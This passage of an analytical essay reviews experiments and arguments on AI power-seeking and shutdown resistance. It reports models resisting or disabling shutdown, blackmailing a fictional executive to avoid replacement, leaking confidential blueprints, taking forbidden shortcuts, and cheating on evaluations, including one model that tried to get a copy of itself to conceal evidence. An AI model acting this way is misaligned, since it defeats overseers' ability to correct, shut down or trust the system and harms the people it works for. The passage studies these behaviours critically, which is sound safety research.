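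Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. In his sense, each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has taken it from the others. This stops being true when they want different toppings and won't give way. Similarly, a machine would come into conflict with us only if it wanted something incompatible with what we want and we stood in its way.

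Thorstad also offers a counterexample called Dreamland. Suppose we replace the robot's single off state with a large network of harmless internal states, which it can never leave and in which it counts sheep. If the robot can settle in 97 of these states, and the building still has three rooms, the same calculation gives a 97 per cent probability that the robot will go to Dreamland. If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make machines safe. If it is wrong because a clever machine would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the machine will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown.

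The difficulty is that the probability depends on how we describe the building. If we describe the library as nine separate spots instead of one, the number of end states with the robot on rises from three to eleven, and the probability that staying on is optimal rises from 3/4 to 11/12, although the building hasn't changed.

A defender of the theorem could reply that the difference between a kitchen and a library matters for many goals, while the difference between neighbouring spots on the library floor matters for few. That is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about which goals are likely, and the counting was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

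### Optimal policies and trained ones

Turner and colleagues also point out that machines rarely learn the best possible policy. In their lottery example, one possible policy is to buy the winning ticket, so their measure implies that you have the power to win. This is absurd because you have no way of finding that policy. They suggest an alternative measure that uses only the policies an agent knows about. On this measure, an agent with limited knowledge may gain power by going in one direction when an all-knowing agent would gain more by going in the other. They caution that they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power.

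Turner tried to narrow the gap in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by extending the results to "retargetable" procedures, roughly those that people can direct toward different outcomes by changing their settings. He argues that many useful training methods are like this, and shows that as more power is at stake, a larger share of the settings lead to power-seeking. These results no longer require optimal behaviour, but they still don't establish which settings developers will end up with. At the time, Turner thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course.

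By the time of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner had become a critic of this use of his own work. He warned against applying results about optimal policies to trained ones, because training strengthens actions the agent has tried and does not necessarily give it the goal of getting reward. For example, the optimal policy for Russell's coffee robot is to press the button that disables the human. But if the robot never pressed the button during training, then training could not have strengthened that action, however much reward it would have earned.

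Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about a system that plans to satisfy goals of its own, which training might produce. He had earlier defended studying optimal policies because some training algorithms provably approach an optimal policy if they run long enough. He argued that designers should therefore know what that policy would do and, if it would be dangerous, need a good reason to expect training to stop short of it. He later wrote that he had made a serious error by not listening to a critic on this point. His earlier advice to designers is still sensible, but it gives no estimate of how close to optimal any particular machine will get.

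### What remains of the charge of anthropomorphism

The theorem refutes the claim that only a machine with human traits could have a reason to avoid shutdown. It doesn't assume that the machine feels resentment, wants dominance or fears death. An optimal policy avoids the off state under most reward functions because being off closes more options than staying on does. Maximising a single reward function isn't an especially human habit either, and part of Thorstad's complaint is that people don't behave that way.

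A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that takeover is likely, arguing that training will produce better goals or that real machines are not optimisers. Those objections are serious, but they no longer concern anthropomorphism. Thorstad's own hopes for machines depend on their learning something from us. He reports asking GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence that the model had learned human moral reasoning, but a reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it could act and had something to gain.

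## Game-playing agents that never saw human behaviour

A game-playing agent can act and has points to gain, unlike a chatbot answering a hypothetical question. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers trained several such agents by reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples to imitate. Most of today's AI agents start out as language models, which learn from human writing, so these older experiments are still the cleanest tests of whether dangerous behaviour needs a human trait.

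### The boat that never finished

In the video game CoastRunners, most people try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the game to test agents, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that one trained agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets, timing each turn to hit them just as they reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

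For the boat-racing agent, circling scored better than finishing the race, and the score was its only source of information about the point of the game. This is an example of specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure in a way the designers did not intend. Calling it cheating would suggest that the agent knew the point was to race and ignored it to get a better score, as a person who played like this would.

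Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) traced the fault to the points awarded along the way. Designers often add such "shaping" rewards because an agent that earns nothing before the finish line may never learn to reach it. One safe method is to assign each position a value, such as its closeness to the finish, and add any change in that value to the agent's reward. A boat that circles back to its starting position then gains nothing overall, because its gains and losses cancel out. In CoastRunners, however, the boat earned points for hitting the same targets again on every lap.

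Better shaping would have fixed this game, but careful design can offer only limited guarantees. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two measures unhackable if an agent can never do better on one while doing worse on the other. It proves that if the agent can choose any policy, including partly random ones, two different measures are unhackable only if one of them is constant. An imperfect measure therefore always leaves room for gaming, although the agent may never find it during training.

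The first remedy OpenAI suggested was to have the agent learn from human demonstrations. Nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the race, so an agent that imitated them would too. OpenAI's agent went wrong because it had too few human habits, the opposite of what critics who call the fear anthropomorphic would expect.

### Hiding the ramps

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders scored 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite. Touching an object earned nothing. Agents could lock objects in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. At the start of each round, the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders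 time to prepare.

At first the hiders just ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders learned to push boxes together into a shelter and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to jump into the shelter. Ten million rounds later, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building a shelter.

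Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end at that point. But after a total of 380 million rounds, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulation let agents move themselves even when they were off the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before the seekers could use them.

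Packt Hub lists other ways the agents exploited the physics. Some seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at just the right angle and launched themselves into the air. Without a penalty for leaving the arena, a few hiders learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly. The researchers set a 10-point penalty, the kind of correction LeCun expects designers to make.

Controlling the ramps was purely an instrumental goal, since the hiders earned points only for staying out of sight. If children locked away every ramp before a game, we might call them domineering or spiteful, and even Baker and colleagues write that the agents "intentionally" change their environment. The hiders' behaviour is some evidence against LeCun's claim that instrumental goals drive behaviour only weakly. The evidence is limited because the designers built conflict into the game by making every point one team gained a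 point the other lost. A household robot need not have opponents.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Unlike CoastRunners, the video game CoinRun rewarded exactly what the designers intended, but the agent still learned the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to cross levels full of monsters and obstacles, where the only reward was 10 points for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

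This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Unlike the boat, which scored very well on the stated measure, the CoinRun agent scored badly in the new levels, even though its reward contained no mistake.

An observer might say that the agent "wanted" to reach the end of the level, or perhaps the wall there. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. It had learned something different from the part that chooses actions, so there is no single answer to what the agent wanted.

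Langosco and colleagues also tested for a goal without referring to feelings. They compared how probable each path through a small grid would be if an agent were heading for a particular square or following an arbitrary rule for moving. The first explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a path to where the goal had been during training, and about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, but it shows that "goal-directed" can be a testable claim about behaviour.

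The experiment with keys and chests is more relevant to the fear of takeover. The agent scored only by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key helped it score. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the round trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

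In a person we would call this greed. The keys were useful as a means, but training had led the agent to pursue them for their own sake. Training might also make a machine want power for its own sake by accident, if power had regularly led to reward, although sceptics say that somebody would have to build that in. Keys in a maze are very different from power over people, so this result only suggests how it could happen.

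The CoinRun fault was easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels helped greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization (2022)*, an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. *CoinRun (2023)* reports that another agent went for the coin after it kept learning in the new levels without reward information. The first two fixes require developers to know which features have always gone together in training. That is easy with one coin and one wall, but much harder with the tasks people give office assistants.

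### A button in the warehouse

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small version of the off-switch problem. An agent crosses a warehouse, drawn as a grid of squares, to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point for each step. The direct route passes through a square where, half the time, an interruption stops the agent for the rest of the round. A button off that route disables the interruption.

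*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives the length of the direct route as 8 steps and that of the route past the button as 12. The direct route is worth 42 points if nothing stops the agent, and the route past the button is worth 38. A round lasts at most 100 steps, and a stopped agent keeps losing a point per step, so an interrupted round is worth −100. With a one-in-two chance of interruption, the direct route averages ½ × 42 − ½ × 100, or −29, so pressing the button is better by 67 points.

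Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard learning methods, A2C and Rainbow. The A2C agent learned to press the button and the Rainbow agent did not. A2C learns from what happens under its current policy, so each interruption lowered its estimate of the direct route. Rainbow estimates how much reward the best available moves would bring. It attributed each interruption to the move forced on the agent, so interruptions did not lower its estimate of the direct route. The researchers had to alter their program slightly to make Rainbow record interruptions this way.

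If the first agent disabled its off switch out of fear, it is hard to explain why the second, with the same reward in the same warehouse, left its switch alone. The experiment counts against sceptics who think only a survival instinct could make a machine disable its off switch, and also against the view that every trained agent will do so. The power-seeking theorem describes optimal policies, and only one of the two learning methods found the optimal policy here. In this tiny warehouse, random moves could easily lead an agent onto the button, which gave training a behaviour to reinforce.

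The researchers themselves slipped into describing the agents as if they had motives. They write that both methods "learn to cheat" in a grid where a supervisor is sometimes absent. In another grid, an agent can put a bucket over its head so that every tomato plant looks watered, and the researchers write that the agents "happily" modify their observations.

In 2026, researchers gave the same grids to language models. Gallego found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the longer route past the button, but avoided that route after a few rounds in which it was warned only that some step had been dangerous. In Çağatan and Zhao (2026), *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a single scoring square in a miniature version of the boat race. People can read good motives into machines as easily as bad ones. A version of the Qwen model seemed willing to be interrupted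 because it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect, as its written reasoning showed. After the shutdown, it concluded that it must have picked the object up.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers place shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where it can't tamper with them. In the warehouse, the shutdown button was on the floor, within the agent's reach.

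### Whether a trained agent wants its reward

Turner's theorem about power assumes an agent that maximises reward, but his *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against assuming that trained agents want reward, such as by saying the boat wanted points. He imagines someone training a robot to put away rubbish by pressing a button whenever it does so. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot led it to the bin. The robot may later learn what the button does, but that gives it no reason to seize the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of putting away rubbish.

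Against the usual objection that selecting for high reward must produce agents that seek it, Turner argues that training selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies reward. The CoinRun agent supports his point well because it runs past a coin worth 10 points, which an agent seeking reward would hardly do. The boat is a less clear example, but it would presumably have kept circling if OpenAI had set the value of the targets to zero after training and left the policy alone.

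If Turner is right, we have less reason to fear a machine that takes over to control its own reward, though we could still have reason to fear the goals it did learn. His essay is mainly limited to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed and held that reward is the target for a broad range of learning methods. Turner also said that he had not yet analysed models that begin with pretraining. Pretraining exposes a language model to a great deal of text about rewards, so reinforcement learning may strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there.

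None of these agents sought power in general. The boat could do nothing outside its game, and the CoinRun agent did not even seek the coin in its game. The hide-and-seek agents needed hundreds of millions of rounds to learn six strategies, and Baker and colleagues doubt that their arena would produce a seventh. Practice at hide-and-seek helped only a little, on three of five new tasks in the same simulated world. The experiments show that reward can produce unwanted behaviour without human motives, but they provide very little evidence about whether it would do so on the scale of a takeover.

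### A model whose cheating hid its ability

More capable systems also game their tests. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. The tests measured how long a task the model could complete, in hours of skilled human work. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids, whatever the model's motives. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others its trial submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests.

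The estimate of its ability depends enormously on how the testers score these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle figure has a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It adds that the prompts and exact task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

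The model's exploits resemble the boat's circles, and reward for passing tests could have produced them in the same way. But the effect of reward is much harder to isolate in GPT-5.6 Sol, because it learned first from human writing, which includes a lot about how to cheat and get away with it. METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation itself, which the boat could not do. OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* says that the model "tried to cover its tracks". That phrase describes GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour fairly well, though it would be absurd for the boat. METR's results can't show how much of the behaviour came from reward and how much from human examples.

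## Language models that resist being shut down

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, showed that some language models would interfere with a mechanism for shutting them down. In the headline of *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Live Science attributed to the study the claim that the models might be developing a "survival drive". The warehouse agent did not need such a drive to disable its off switch, but a language model might have learned one from human writing.

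### A maths test that ends early

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers Palisade's study the most comprehensive of its kind. Palisade's researchers gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, each model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the study, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

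An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only after they wrote that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". In February 2026, Palisade Research reported similar behaviour in a language model controlling a robot. An explicit instruction again reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

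Thorstad objects that the problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen. That is fair for the runs with an explicit instruction, but in the runs without one, three models resisted nearly every time. His other objections are stronger. Palisade studied a single task, and a model that carried on with it harmed nobody. A catastrophe would ruin many of the goals a machine might have, so a model that resists shutdown during a maths test wouldn't necessarily resist if carrying on would cause one.

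### Three explanations and how to separate them

A model with a survival drive would treat staying on as a final goal. A model without one might still treat it as an instrumental goal, because it can't finish the maths problems if it is off. Or it might fail to work out which instruction takes priority, the one to solve the problems or the one to allow the shutdown.

Suppose a caretaker flicks the lights at closing time and a cleaner keeps mopping. The cleaner might dread going home, want to finish the floor, or not realise the signal was meant for him. The caretaker could learn more by flicking the lights after the floor was done, or by telling him plainly to leave. Similar changes to the maths test would help distinguish between the explanations.

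| Change to the test | Survival drive | Finishing the task | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task | Resists | Complies | Complies |
| Shutdown means permanent replacement | Resists more | Little change | Little change |
| Instructions clearly put shutdown first | Still resists | Depends which matters more to it | Complies |

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reported all three changes in July 2025. They built a close copy of Palisade's test and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting any response except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, even if the model only tried to save its work. By this standard, Gemini complied 7 per cent of the time without an instruction about shutdown and 84 per cent when the prompt told it to allow shutdown.

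They then told the model that shutdown took precedence over everything else and explained how to comply. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, so its true failure rate in that set-up is probably below about 0.3 per cent. It also complied every time when they kept the clear instruction but added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. Even with the original, unclear instructions, Gemini complied every time when the shutdown came only after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs of each of these versions. Thorstad concludes that we should hesitate to treat Palisade's findings as strong evidence that models resist shutdown when the request and the reasons for it are clear.

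Gemini's written reasoning also suggests confusion. In 89 per cent of the failures that remained after the first, less clear instruction, its reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. The researchers used Gemini to classify the reasoning and checked a sample by hand. These results don't rule out a mild preference for survival, but in this test any such preference was weaker than the models' tendency to follow a clear instruction.

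Palisade's researchers agreed that the resistance came substantially from something like a drive to complete tasks, and said they had never attributed it to a general wish to survive. But they pointed out that a similar instruction had not eliminated resistance in every model they tested. They also argued that, with so many possible prompts, someone can find one that removes almost any behaviour. By the same reasoning, it matters how hard researchers searched for the behaviour, and Palisade says it found the resistance on roughly its second attempt.

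### Obeying a clear instruction

Some readers of the DeepMind analysis thought it confirmed the instrumental argument. If a model resists because shutdown would stop it finishing its task, it is doing what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. A clear instruction can outweigh the model's reason to resist without removing it, as Omohundro's chess robot lets the technician unplug it if its designers give that outcome enough value.

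The DeepMind researchers replied that the source of the goal matters. If a user sets the goal in a prompt, another sentence in the prompt can limit it. A goal that the model carried from one conversation to the next would be much harder to control. This is a good reason to be less alarmed by the maths test, but it applies only to conflicts that somebody has thought to mention in the prompt.

The maths test still doesn't show very well whether a model resists shutdown to finish the task or because it is confused, since the instruction that removed the confusion also told the model how much the task mattered. A better test would give the model a clear rule and a task it could finish only by breaking that rule.

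### When the permitted route is blocked

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on seven office tasks, such as finishing an analysis before a virtual computer shuts down or keeping a cloud service running on too small a budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as interfering with the shutdown controls or taking another team's credits. Each model attempted eight versions of every task three times. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent.

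Four of the eight versions are especially useful for identifying the cause.

| Version of the tasks | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

The models almost never used the permitted shortcut when it didn't help, though we would expect them to use it fairly often if they had a general desire for resources or control. Telling them that success was critical made no difference, and adding what the researchers call existential framing did not increase the rate. The models took the forbidden shortcut most often when they could not complete the task without it.

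Confusion is a less convincing explanation here than in the maths test. In a separate audit, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed that in 83 of the 86 cases the model took a shortcut to get the task done. In 69 of them, the model had opened the policy or another document that set out the limits before it acted, although this doesn't prove that it understood the rule. In 74, it had tried the official route first.

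Two Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. When GPT-5.5 could not fix the budget by the official route, it reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. It had the same incentive as the models that took the credits, so an incentive alone doesn't determine what a model will do. In a small follow-up on the blocked tasks, reminding the two Gemini models of the policy reduced their shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18.

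### Does reinforcement learning increase the risk?

If optimisation pressure makes models pursue instrumental goals, more reinforcement learning might strengthen the tendency. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), He, Li and colleagues asked whether language models trained mainly by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue such goals than models trained on human preferences. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks in six groups, including evading shutdown, making copies of itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second language model judges whether each reply shows the behaviour. But finished models usually also differ in size, data and safety training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

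Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided much of this difficulty by giving the same 76 tasks to sixteen versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved during its training. The model showed instrumental behaviour in 25 per cent of the tasks after its developers had trained it on examples of good answers, and in 38 per cent after they had trained it on preferences. During the next stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics and coding, the rate rose to 46 per cent by step 200 but fell to 12 per cent by the end.

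The increase after preference training may be partly chance. The model began to show the behaviour in 18 tasks and stopped showing it in 8, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time. The overall fall from 25 to 12 per cent is more convincing, since the model stopped showing the behaviour in 13 tasks and started in only 3, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2 per cent of the time. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 36 to 22 per cent, although the researchers tested only its first and last versions.

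These results are evidence against the idea that more optimisation always produces more instrumental behaviour, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is safe. As Alparslan and colleagues point out, rewarding correct maths or code does little to directly encourage a model to gather resources or preserve itself. The hide-and-seek agents, by contrast, learned to lock away the ramps because doing so raised their score. A fairer test would train a language model on long tasks in which extra resources or uninterrupted running time helped it earn reward.

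The measurements are also rough. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of replies on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak. The models describe what they would do, so a high score may reflect a willingness to write a sinister plan more than a tendency to carry one out. Some of the prompts are close to requests for such a plan. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, with instructions to include "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". The researchers also limited replies to 1,024 tokens (words or fragments of words). If the later versions reasoned at greater length before answering, the limit may have cut off more of their plans, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

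### Lessons from ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare studies of "scheming" AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. They say leading prompts ruined that earlier research. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded everything that passed between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. Nim's best-known long "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange. Terrace found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

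Summerfield and colleagues argue that many AI studies rely on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions, don't say clearly what would count as scheming, and use words like "pretending" too freely. They want better methods partly because they take the danger seriously. They suggest repeating shutdown experiments with a harmless cover story. For example, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. If the model wavered between the desserts as it did between finishing its task and shutting down, conflicting instructions would explain both results, and there would be no need to assume that the model feared being shut down.

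This control would help identify the cause, but it couldn't show that the behaviour was harmless. A model that handles conflicting instructions badly might only annoy people in a restaurant but could do serious damage if it ran a hospital's computers.

One researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need controls. But if a developer says that its model always follows the rules, one clear failure is enough to refute the claim, even without a control. Summerfield and colleagues also object to talk of a model's beliefs and desires, comparing the model to an actor whose role as a gangster tells us little about him offstage. The researcher replied that words like "want" can still describe the character accurately, and that users mostly deal with one character, the assistant. That seems right as long as researchers show that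 the character behaves consistently, which requires more evidence than a few dramatic transcripts.

Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which language models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may be following patterns in human data, which could include an instinct to protect loved ones and even strangers. They also mention "something resembling AI solidarity". Controls are especially important here, and one would be to replace the threatened model with a database that is equally useful for the task. If the models protected the database just as often, usefulness would be enough to explain their behavior.

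*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) instead looks for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. Suppose a model recommends replacing an outdated system when advising as an outsider, but opposes the replacement when the same facts describe the model itself. The merits of the replacement can't explain the difference. The model might value its own survival, but it might also be copying what people tend to say when someone proposes to replace them.

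## Blackmail, villains and motives learned from human text

A model that copies what people say when facing replacement might also copy what desperate people do. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described experiments in which language models blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to shut them down. The results complicate both sides' arguments, because the models seemed to act on human motives they may have learned from human writing.

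### Alex and the five o'clock wipe

In the main scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI agent that reads all of a fictional company's emails and can send its own without approval. Its instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is adopting a more global outlook, and that Kyle Johnson, a new executive, plans to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. that day and install a model that shares this outlook. Alex also learns that Kyle, who is married, is having an affair.

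In the first demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 found the emails about the affair seven minutes before it was due to be shut down. It listed five options, including accepting the shutdown and telling Kyle's wife, then sent Kyle a message hinting that it could damage him personally.

The researchers turned the scenario into a text prompt and ran it 100 times with each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and GPT-4o in 15 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick never did with the original prompt, but it did in 12 per cent of runs after the researchers made a small addition.

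We can't infer from these rates how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone. The researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and had closed off the honest alternatives with emails implying that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was out of reach, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would agree with him. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use, and acknowledged a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage must eventually go off. A model that reads about an affair may treat it as something the plot requires it to use. *Lessons from a Chimp* criticises AI research for leading prompts of this kind.

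### Removing the threat or the conflict

Changing the scenario gave more informative results. Some versions removed the conflict between Alex's goal and the company's. Others removed the threat of replacement, and for these the researchers tested a different offence, leaking confidential defence blueprints to a rival company that asks for them and claims to share Alex's goal. The table gives the results for five of the 16 models, as percentages of runs.

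| Model | Blackmail, with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaking, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |

In the version with only a threat, the researchers gave the model no particular goal, and the emails said its replacement had exactly the same priorities. An agent that valued its continued operation only as a means to its goals should have had little reason to resist. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, would let a technician unplug it if an identical copy could play its remaining games. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80 per cent to about zero, which fits this pattern, but Claude Opus 4's fell only to 86 per cent.

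That looks like a wish to survive, but the models' written reasoning was mixed. Some wrote that the replacement might not have the same priorities, a doubt that would restore the instrumental reason to resist. Others wrote that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. A few went straight to statements such as "Self-preservation is critical." Anthropic could not tell how much of the blackmail came from a desire to survive, how much from bad reasoning and how much from suspicion of the set-up.

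Survival can't explain the leaks, because the emails guaranteed that the model would stay in operation. Leaking the blueprints would not increase its influence either, yet all 16 models leaked them at least occasionally. We can't compare the last column directly with the other two because leaking and blackmail are different offences, but it shows that a goal alone can lead a model to betray its employer.

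When the researchers removed the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed Kyle, and the only leak occurred in a single run of Llama 4 Maverick. Models with a general tendency to be cruel or seek power would presumably still have used the affair against him occasionally.

Claude Opus 4 also leaked documents under each of eight goals, which formed four opposing pairs. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, but the leak rate depended heavily on the goal. It was 84 per cent when the instructions favoured individual autonomy and 2 per cent when they put ethical principles first.

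Confusion about the rules explains the blackmail less well than it explained the maths test. A clear instruction had completely stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown, but when researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell only from 96 to 37 per cent. Some models also described blackmail as unethical before they did it.

A model might misbehave because it recognises a test and plays along. To examine this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. Playing along would produce the opposite pattern. However, the comparison groups runs by the model's own statements, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour, so it is weaker than one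 in which the researchers controlled the model's belief.

### A story the model had read before

Yudkowsky wrote in a 2001 footnote that a fairly stupid AI might copy retaliation from human literature. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for the blackmail in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They considered whether post-training had accidentally encouraged it, but concluded that it was largely learned in pretraining and that post-training had failed to remove it. Nearly all the training meant to make the Claude 4 models behave well consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of an agent using tools such as email. They suggested that when one of these models had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

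On this account, Claude treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and does what an AI in such a story would do. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude "most likely" learned from science fiction what to expect of AIs. The Jerusalem Post repeated the explanation and noted that fictional AIs often rebel when someone tries to deactivate them.

The science-fiction explanation is an unproven hypothesis. Kutasov and colleagues did not trace the blackmail to particular stories, or remove such stories from pretraining to see whether it stopped. Their experiments do support the broader claim that the behaviour came from pretraining. Repeating their post-training on a small scale slightly reduced the misbehaviour, which is hard to explain if post-training had caused it. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other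 than Claude. The name Claude seems to bring out the character that post-training shaped, while another name leaves more room for the model's expectations of AIs in general.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well. The stories reduced blackmail even though they were not about it. In a larger experiment, the researchers combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. These results show that stories can change how a model behaves under threat, but not that bad stories caused the blackmail, since training can reduce a behaviour without reversing whatever caused it.

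### Reasons worked better than examples

The most direct remedy had surprisingly little effect. The researchers wrote thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, each with a tempting but unethical way to reach a goal, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided it. The model's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

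The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the responses also discussed the ethics of the choice. The AI resisted in both sets of data, so the improvement probably came from the reasons it gave. With roughly three times as much data of the second kind, the rate fell to about 1 per cent.

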